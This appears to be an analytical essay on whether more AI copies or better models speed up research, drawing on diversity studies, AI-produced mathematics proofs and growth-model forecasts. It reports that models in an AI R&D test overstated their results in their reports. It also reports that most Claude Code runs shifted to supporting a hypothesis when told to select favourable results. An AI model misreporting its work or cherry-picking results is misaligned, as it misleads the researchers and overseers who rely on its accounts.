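An earlier study found more repetition. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, even though they listed the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt and told the model not to repeat them. In the Poisson model of discovery, this is like having 20 discoverers for every idea, so doubling the number of attempts would add almost nothing.

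The ideas looked original when considered one at a time. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from gave the AI's best ones 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for ideas from human researchers. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each spent over 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas. But the projects based on human ideas then scored higher on many measures.

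Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition in a wider range of tasks. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

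The ideas repeat much less than these figures suggest, though some of the repetition is real. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The count of 200 distinct research ideas may have the same problem, since it treated any two ideas with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates, though it used a different embedding model.

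There was also no comparison with human answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity and might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compares people's ideas with GPT-4o's, though for products rather than research. The researchers asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each. To avoid judging ideas by their wording, they classified each one by its area of fitness, the need it served and the form it took. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, while GPT-4o's covered 89.

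Nearly all of this difference came from the first idea in each session. After that, people and GPT-4o sessions added new categories at the same rate, about one per idea. But the first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Even ten identical ideas would cover three categories, so GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were nearly all the same. On this evidence, a single copy explores about as widely as a person, but a hundred copies explore much less than a hundred people because they start with similar ideas.

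Discussion can reduce variety further. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 research proposals from discussions between agents. They measured the effective number of distinct ideas in a set of proposals. When the groups grew from three agents to seven, this number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

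This is weaker evidence against large groups than it looks, because each discussion ended in one proposal whatever the group's size. There was little reason to expect seven agents to produce more than twice the variety of three. Comparing kinds of group is more informative. Groups of agents playing junior researchers of equal rank produced the equivalent of 8.1 distinct proposals, while groups playing experts from different fields produced 4.7. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9.

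### Twenty copies analysing the same data

In research on real data, copies have shown as much variety as people. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 73 teams of social scientists used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The study ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each and compared them with 20 randomly chosen human teams. In each run, the agent designed its own study, wrote the code and drew a conclusion, with no memory of earlier runs.

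Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues checked each model for 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of choices both made divided by the number at least one made. The median overlap was about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams. In more than 90% of the Claude Code pairs, the two models came from different runs, so this result mostly compares separate copies. It is strong evidence that copies don't always converge on one way of working.

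Codex did worse on this measure, with a median overlap of 0.70, although it tried about as many models as people did. Both agents also varied less than people in their choice of countries. Only 5 to 10% of their runs included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the human teams.

A misleading instruction can push nearly all of a model's copies towards the same wrong conclusion, even when their analyses differ. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that supported it rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, although the estimates hardly changed. The number of Codex runs that supported it rose only from 3 to 5.

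### Choosing a question and choosing an analysis

The social-science agents already had a question and a dataset, so they had to make many small choices rather than one large one. Copies with the same preferences will rarely make all of them the same way. Suppose an analysis involves ten yes-or-no choices, and each copy picks the usual option 80% of the time. Two copies will agree on any one choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but on all ten only 2% of the time. Choosing a research direction is more like making one of these choices, so two copies will often choose the same direction.

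The settings differed in other ways too. The social-science agents worked alone and had no score to maximise, while Wen and colleagues' agents could see which methods were scoring well. But Deng and colleagues' sessions also couldn't see one another's ideas, and they still began with similar ones.

Varied analyses help show whether a finding depends on how researchers handled the data. A company that wants new discoveries from a thousand copies also needs them to ask different questions, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 41 million papers which found that AI tools made individual scientists more productive but narrowed the range of topics that scientists collectively studied.

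### Ways to spread copies out

The remedy with the best evidence is to give copies different starting points. In the correlation example, suppose a thousand copies are divided equally among ten unrelated directions, and only copies in the same direction share a draw of S. At a correlation of 0.75, this raises the expected best from 1.6 standard deviations above the mean to about 2.6. A hundred directions would raise it to about 3.1, so the first ten provide most of the benefit. These figures assume that all the directions are equally promising. If the copies would otherwise have crowded into the best direction, spreading them out lowers the average, but the ten directions could be a full standard deviation worse on average and the expected best would still be about the same as without spreading.

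Giving each copy a different persona works in a similar way. When Deng and colleagues assigned each GPT-4o session a randomly chosen ordinary person, such as a retired politician who campaigned for library funding, the sessions covered 208 combinations, the same number as the people. Personas based on well-known fitness entrepreneurs gave only 164, probably because the model associates such people with similar ideas. When the model also had to list short titles and make them more different before writing out its ideas, the sessions became more varied than the people. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary personas produced less varied first ideas than with GPT-4o.

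A developer can also compare ideas before assigning them. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated several research directions for each of 95 AI researchers from a detailed profile of that person's work. Their system then picked one for each researcher, marking down any direction that resembled one already given to someone else. This reduced the average similarity between each direction and its closest match from 0.66 to 0.61, while the directions suited their researchers almost exactly as well as before. The same method could assign work to agents if the candidate directions are varied enough.

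Rewording the request changes the language more than the ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the answers' variety more than tripled. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

Mixing models from different companies may help less than expected, since Jiang and colleagues found that such models give very similar answers. In the social-science trial, the median overlap between a Claude Code model and a Codex model was 0.55, lower than between two Codex models but higher than between two Claude Code models. Replacing half of a Claude Code team with Codex models would therefore have made the team's analyses more alike.

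Limiting communication between agents has had mixed results. In Chen and colleagues' trials, discussions began with more variety when agents wrote down their own ideas before reading anyone else's, and splitting a group into subgroups kept its members criticising one another for longer. But GPT-5.1 agents produced a narrow range of proposals under every arrangement the researchers tried. Wen and colleagues got the best results when they shared more, copying every finding into each agent's workspace for it to browse. Their agents had different starting directions, which may be why they could learn from one another's results without all adopting the same approach.

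## What AI systems have discovered so far, and how

The simplest way to stop copies of a model from repeating one another is to give each copy a different problem. OpenAI did this on a large scale with an unreleased model, and on 6 October 2026 it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts the model had written. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each group either solves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

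### One prompt for each problem

If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. Agents that work on different problems can't duplicate one another's work, so 8,000 problems of similar difficulty should yield about twice as many results as 4,000. That would put the parallel-returns exponent λ at 1. But mathematicians had already found 4,000 questions worth answering, and the number of good open problems may not grow as fast as the number of agents.

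The success rate doesn't show what extra copies would add on any one problem. Suppose OpenAI gave the 3,600 or so remaining problems to new copies of the same model. If the first copies had been unlucky, the new copies would solve about 9% of them, or roughly 340. If the remaining problems were beyond the model's ability, the new copies would solve almost none, and only a better model would help.

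The total thinking time is also only partly known. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot that spends more computation on each answer. If the failures took as long as the successes, the whole project used about 12,000 hours. One copy of the model working without a break would have needed 500 days, while 4,000 copies could have finished in an afternoon. But the published average covers only the successes, and a model may well work longer on a problem it can't solve.

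Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed even less. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten long-standing problems and estimated that the tokens needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), who read this as a price per problem, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. If about one problem in eleven was solvable, as in October, ten solutions would have taken about 108 attempts and cost about 11 times the published figure. That would still be cheap, but the model would have failed on most of the problems it tried.

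The number of attempts is known for First Proof, a set of ten research problems that OpenAI's models tried in February. OpenAI (2026) published all ten attempts and judged that at least five were probably correct. It first counted a sixth, the answer to problem 2, but withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. People also worked with the models by hand, so the results don't measure what the models could do alone.

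Mistakes like that are less likely when a computer can check the proof. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument, which gives mathematics a nearly perfect scorer. About 45% of the October papers came with proof code of this kind, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A company with such a scorer can run thousands of attempts and discard the failures without asking a mathematician to read them.

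People cannot always build on a correct proof. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for most of her career, found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, according to her husband's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026). The paper's results were scattered, many citations were irrelevant, and the central construction was unlike anything she had expected.

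The accumulation model depends on researchers absorbing one another's results, so unreadable proofs could slow human mathematicians down, though they may be much less of an obstacle for AI systems. In October, for example, OpenAI's model found a faster way to multiply large n-by-n matrices, in which the number of steps grows as n^(9/4). Seven weeks later, Aaronson reported that OpenAI had also proved that no method can do better. Anyone working on the second result at least knew from the first which exponent to aim for.

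### A mathematician guiding a model

Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, took far more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November. Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks the next day (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

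Alpöge had hoped to work on the problem since he was a student and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful. Mathematicians proved an easier version of the hypothesis long ago, for functions rather than whole numbers. One proof of that version, by Stepanov, uses functions that equal zero several times over at the same point. This property, called multiplicity, has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting, then steered the work towards a situation where the same trick might succeed.

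Claude did much of the work from there. It proposed replacing multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry functions with certain symmetries from one setting to another. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics it used. The whole effort took about six weeks.

Claude had tried the problem before. Anthropic disclosed in August that the model had failed to prove the hypothesis but had obtained a new result on a related question. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined that result. Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference between August and November, but the model may also have improved in the meantime, and other discoveries had appeared.

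Some of those discoveries came from a competitor, OpenAI. Alpöge recognised an argument in its published work as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, a simpler relative of what he needed. The proof therefore fits both models of discovery. One unusually well-prepared mathematician and one very able AI system made the decisive steps, but they drew on decades of other people's number theory and on OpenAI's results. There is no sign that many parallel copies were essential.

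In other cases, people did much less of the thinking. In November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas with little intellectual help from them. The three then checked and simplified the argument. Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the same problem.

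### Two proofs on the same day

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart to P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science. Valiant's conjecture concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only as a power of the matrix's size. The two proofs show that no such power is enough for the permanent.

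The releases came about four hours apart, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Release dates don't show whether the two discoveries were independent, even though this looks like a perfect multiple. OpenAI's model might have had time to read Anthropic's paper and rework it, since the average October result took about three hours of thinking.

The contents of the proofs make it unlikely that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Anthropic showed that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) steps, ignoring constants. OpenAI proved a weaker bound, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. If OpenAI had reworked Anthropic's proof, it would have had little reason to publish a weaker result. 张 notes that the arguments also differ at several key steps. OpenAI most likely had its own proof already and released it quickly after Anthropic's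 came out.

However, the two discoveries were less separate than "independent" suggests. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. Both proofs compress the problem and then use diagonalisation, a classic method that constructs an object differing from every item on a list. For years, a research programme called Geometric Complexity Theory had approached this question through algebraic geometry. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's Computational Complexity post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). OpenAI's proof also bypasses the programme. Both companies' models presumably learned from much the same published mathematics, which may have led them to the same alternative.

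The case is best described as a true multiple made by similar discoverers. It suggests that either laboratory could have replaced the other almost at once. If Anthropic had never attempted the problem, the world would probably still have had a proof the same day. But human theorists had failed to find one for 47 years, so nobody without a comparable AI system was an obvious substitute for either company.

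The second proof also shows that a competitor may add little on a famous problem. It provided a check and a somewhat different argument, but no new theorem of comparable importance. Aaronson also credits both companies with another major result, refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The matrix-multiplication results came from OpenAI and the Riemann proof from Anthropic. Like Ogburn and Thomas's list, these few cases can't be used to estimate how often separate groups make the same discovery.

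A better test would be to give both companies' models the same 4,000 problems. Suppose each solved 372 of them. If their successes were unrelated, both models would solve about 35 of the same problems, and the second company would add about 337 new results. If both models solved just the easiest problems, they would solve nearly the same ones, and the second company would add almost nothing.

### What the companies have not disclosed

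The published accounts describe how each discovery was made more clearly than how much effort went into it:

| Result (2026) | How it was produced | Known failures | Known computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten problems, August | One model found the solutions, and people prepared the papers with it | None given | About $2,000 of tokens for the solutions |
| OpenAI's 372 results, October | Mostly one agent and one prompt each | About 3,600 problems | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |
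| Riemann hypothesis, November | A mathematician guiding Claude | The August attempt | None given |
| VP ≠ VNP, November (Anthropic) | An internal model, with people helping on the presentation | None given | None given |

Anthropic says that an internal research version of Claude found the argument for VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). "Claude" could mean one agent working for a day or thousands working for a month. This matters because success by a single agent would show the value of a better model, while success by one agent in ten thousand would also show the value of running many agents.

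Alpöge wrote a long account of the confusion that preceded his proof, then, on another mathematician's advice, replaced it with a short timeline. The change probably made his statement easier to read, but it also removed the best evidence of how many wrong turns he and Claude took and how often he had to redirect the work.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which used about 10,000 agents, is the main example of a large team producing a famous result. Most of the October results needed only one agent each, which suggests that a single strong model could solve many open problems, though the hardest ones may still require a team.

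### Choosing the next experiment

Mathematics suits current AI systems unusually well, because a question can stay fixed for decades and a computer can check the answer. AI research depends more on experiments, which take time and computing power, so someone has to decide which ones to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this skill, which it calls experimental research taste, by giving models a research problem and measuring how well they designed experiments and learned from the results.

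They divided the work between two agents to keep this separate from programming ability. The model under test proposed experiments, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the code, ran the experiments and reported back. The eight tasks included choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip within a 120-hour period.

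The human competitors were 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the standard and calculated:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

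If the expert reached a score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is very uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

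The comparison favored the humans, because the human standard was the best result from an average of three experts per task, while Opus 5.5's figure averages several attempts at each task. If expert quality follows a normal distribution, the best of three is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For the price of one expert, a company could run the model about 30 times on a task and keep the best attempt.

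The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The two trends can differ because the multiplier measures how quickly a model matches the expert's final score and excludes any progress after that. A model that matches the expert in 10 hours and then makes no progress for 30 has a multiplier of 4, but its final result is no better than the expert's.

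TasteVal is relevant to the choice between better models and more copies because each attempt had only one chip and ran one experiment at a time. A higher multiplier therefore means fewer or shorter steps in sequence, which extra copies can't provide. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. On this evidence, a better model can reduce the delay caused by serial depth.

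The test covers only part of research taste, though. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and deliberately picked ones with quick feedback and easily verified results. Their finding would bring forward at least one forecast of AI progress, but only if the skill carries over to longer and less clearly defined research.

### Inventing methods and answering open questions

Two other tests came closer to open-ended research, and the models did much worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method to match a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

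Both models also overstated their results in their reports. A company running a thousand such agents would receive a thousand overly optimistic reports, and someone would have to repeat the experiments to find the best idea. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

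The agents completed all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the original authors'. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, or 7% of the time available, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

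More computing power alone would therefore have made little difference. More copies might have helped if some had stuck with the ambitious ideas. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all of the failures recurred. Extra attempts can't fix weaknesses that appear in every run, just as they can't improve the part of a best-of-N score that all attempts share.

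Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and the original researchers had spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. The models were also older than Opus 5.5, the leader on TasteVal. Experimental efficiency is doubling every three months, so these tests may already understate what current models can do. Still, differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast in results. In TasteVal, a score showed the model whether each experiment had helped, whereas in the other two tests the agents had to come up with a new method or decide for themselves when a question was properly answered.

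### Faster progress at Anthropic

A company's overall rate of progress covers all of these skills at once. The independent evaluator METR (2026) estimated Anthropic's rate from the company's internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

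The estimate can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of more copies, because Anthropic improved its models during the same period in which AI took on more of its research. A doubled pace is also compatible with very different values of λ. Suppose Anthropic used agents as heavily as OpenAI did in August, when agents supplied 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday was worth as much as a person's, total research labour was 4.1 times the human labour, and a doubled pace implies a λ of about 0.5. If an agent's workday was worth only a third as much, total labour was about twice the human labour, and λ is about 1.

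With the same number of people and a thousand times as many agents, research would be about 28 times as fast under the first assumption and about 500 times as fast under the second. Anthropic could narrow the range by keeping the same model for a few months while changing the number of agents, or by introducing a new model without giving its agents more computing power. Either experiment would hold back an improvement from part of Anthropic's research, which a company racing its competitors has little incentive to do.

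## Growth models and forecasts of many AI researchers

Without experiments that vary the number of agents at an AI company, forecasters rely on an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to explain growth in whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

This is Chan and colleagues' equation, written for the growth rate of technology (A) rather than its change. L is research labour, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units. In forecasts about AI, A usually means software efficiency, which doubles when a developer can get the same performance from half the computing power. The exponent β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, doubling A halves the percentage improvement that the same researchers make in a year.

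If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability, the pace of progress would at first rise 16-fold at λ = 0.4 (roughly what most of the timed trials with AI agents implied), 126-fold at λ = 0.7 and 1,000-fold at λ = 1. The boost would then fade as the researchers used up the easier improvements and A^(−β) fell.

### Crowding and harder ideas

In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented how much harder progress had become in a range of industries. Chan and colleagues cite their findings for computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where sustaining the same rate of progress came to take far more research labour. Doubling chip density, for example, eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

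*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom and colleagues, reports that progress per researcher has fallen. Crowding could produce the same decline even if ideas are no harder to find than before, because each additional researcher might mostly repeat what others are doing.

Aggregate data can't easily separate crowding among researchers from ideas getting harder to find. In rough figures from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, computer algorithms in general improve by 28% a year while the number of researchers grows by 7%. For the pace to stay steady, the growth in researchers has to offset the growing difficulty exactly, so λ × 7% must equal β × 28%. That is true if λ = 1 and β = 0.25, meaning no crowding and ideas that get harder fairly quickly. It is also true if λ = 0.4 and β = 0.1, meaning a lot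 of crowding and ideas that get harder slowly. The historical records would look the same in both cases, but a thousandfold increase in researchers would raise the pace 1,000-fold in the first case and 16-fold in the second.

Economists can therefore estimate only the ratio λ/β from steady growth. They call this ratio r, the returns to research, and in this example it is 4. To measure λ alone, they would need a sudden, large change in the number of researchers while technology stayed about the same. The deaths and dismissals that economists have studied were sudden but small. The average λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues take from three AI subfields comes from historical growth, so it is a weak guide to the effect of a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that λ is at most 1 and estimates only ratios.

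The ratio r determines how much a one-off increase in researchers can improve technology before progress slows to its original pace. With a thousand times as many researchers, that improvement is a factor of 1,000^r. If r is 1, technology improves a thousandfold, and λ determines how long that takes. Suppose software efficiency now triples every year, so that a thousandfold improvement would take just over six years at the current pace. The larger workforce would achieve it in about 11 months at λ = 1 and 26 months at λ = 0.4. These times differ much less than the initial speed-ups do because, for the same r, a lower λ means that ideas get harder to find more slowly.

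### When AI does the research

Once AI systems do all the research, better software increases the number of researchers, which it doesn't do when the researchers are human. Doubling the systems' efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so L grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of technology becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

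Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers, and each later doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers again. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop the process first. The pace stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to r = 1.

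Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from one doubling every 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With the same r but a λ of 0.4, each doubling would take 93% as long as the last, and the tenfold speedup would take about four and a half years.

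These calculations assume the accumulation model, in which the whole workforce can build on every result. They count exceptional and ordinary researchers equally.

### Estimates for AI software

Most estimates of r compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli collects several of them:

| Field or measure | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
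| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| AI software in general (Forethought) | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1. The vision and language figures come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used publication records to measure research effort. That measure leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields, such as residual connections, a technique used in language models that owes much to computer vision. Their measure of results is also crude, because it relies on an average rate of improvement rather than a year-by-year record. Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have got most of what they can from such data and should now run experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power.

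The estimates for AI also mostly measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run trained models. Forethought's range is higher partly because Eth and Davidson allow for improvements after the main training run and for entirely new capabilities, and think each might double r.

A more serious problem is that AI companies' computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period. More chips allowed more experiments, so the estimates of researchers' contributions may include progress that came from hardware. Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose hardware stays fixed.

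The reduction could be larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If labour also accounts for a third of what research achieves and computing power for the rest, doubling the number of researchers without adding computing power raises effective research effort by only 26%. Each estimate of r then falls to a third of its value. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the other central estimates in the table also fall below 1.

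That calculation assumes that labour can always make up for a shortage of chips at the same rate. The limit would be stricter if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues report that AI research could not accelerate through software alone in that case. The limit would be looser if small experiments predict what works at large scale, and Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But on current evidence, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers without a matching increase in chips may mostly produce ideas that nobody can test.

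### A few large innovations or many small ones

A few big innovations may have contributed much of the progress that the growth equation treats as a steady flow. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined this possibility for the algorithms behind language models. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's team estimated that algorithms became about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. Over 11 years, these rates compound to improvements of 86-fold and about 24,000-fold.

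Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain at large scale to the switch from an older network design to the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage is large when developers train a model with a lot of computing power, but relatively small when they use less. Many of the other innovations improved efficiency modestly.

This suggests that contributions are very unequal, as the individual-insight model predicts. But the estimates don't show whether only a few people could have come up with the Transformer, and the value of adding many more researchers depends on that.

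The result also makes past growth a less reliable guide to a future with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which A is the quality of algorithms, T is the computing power for training, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 100 changes nothing, because the company doesn't have enough chips to benefit from the better algorithms. They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Companies were buying more chips every year, so researchers may have looked mainly for algorithms that would work well at larger scale. With hardware fixed, researchers might look for different ones.

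### Better models or more copies

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and proposes an alternative that separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, which determines how much AI labour the company's chips can supply.

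In this model, research consists of many tasks that all need doing, so extra AI labour eventually has to wait for people to finish the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research capacity by at most a factor of (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). The parameter σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the formula gives:

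| Share of tasks AI can do | Gain from AI labour worth 1,000 times the human staff | Gain from unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 90% | About 200-fold | About 370-fold |
| 99% | About 960-fold | About 130,000-fold |

These gains in research capacity don't account for crowding. With a λ of 0.4, a 200-fold gain would speed up progress only about eightfold. When AI can do half the tasks, increasing its labour from a thousand times the human staff to an unlimited amount adds almost nothing, while extending AI to more tasks adds a great deal. The gain from adding more AI researchers therefore depends on their ability, a result that combines the two models of discovery.

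Progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, which requires returns above 1 for each. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the data. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, so progress is usually limited more by a shortage of AI labour than by a shortage of tasks AI can do.

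That result depends heavily on how Tadepalli measures capability. The estimate assumes that AI can do every research task that would take a human expert up to a certain time, and none that would take longer. Each time that limit doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining work. If some short tasks require insight that AI lacks, capability could be growing much more slowly. The model still lets quantity replace quality within a task and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

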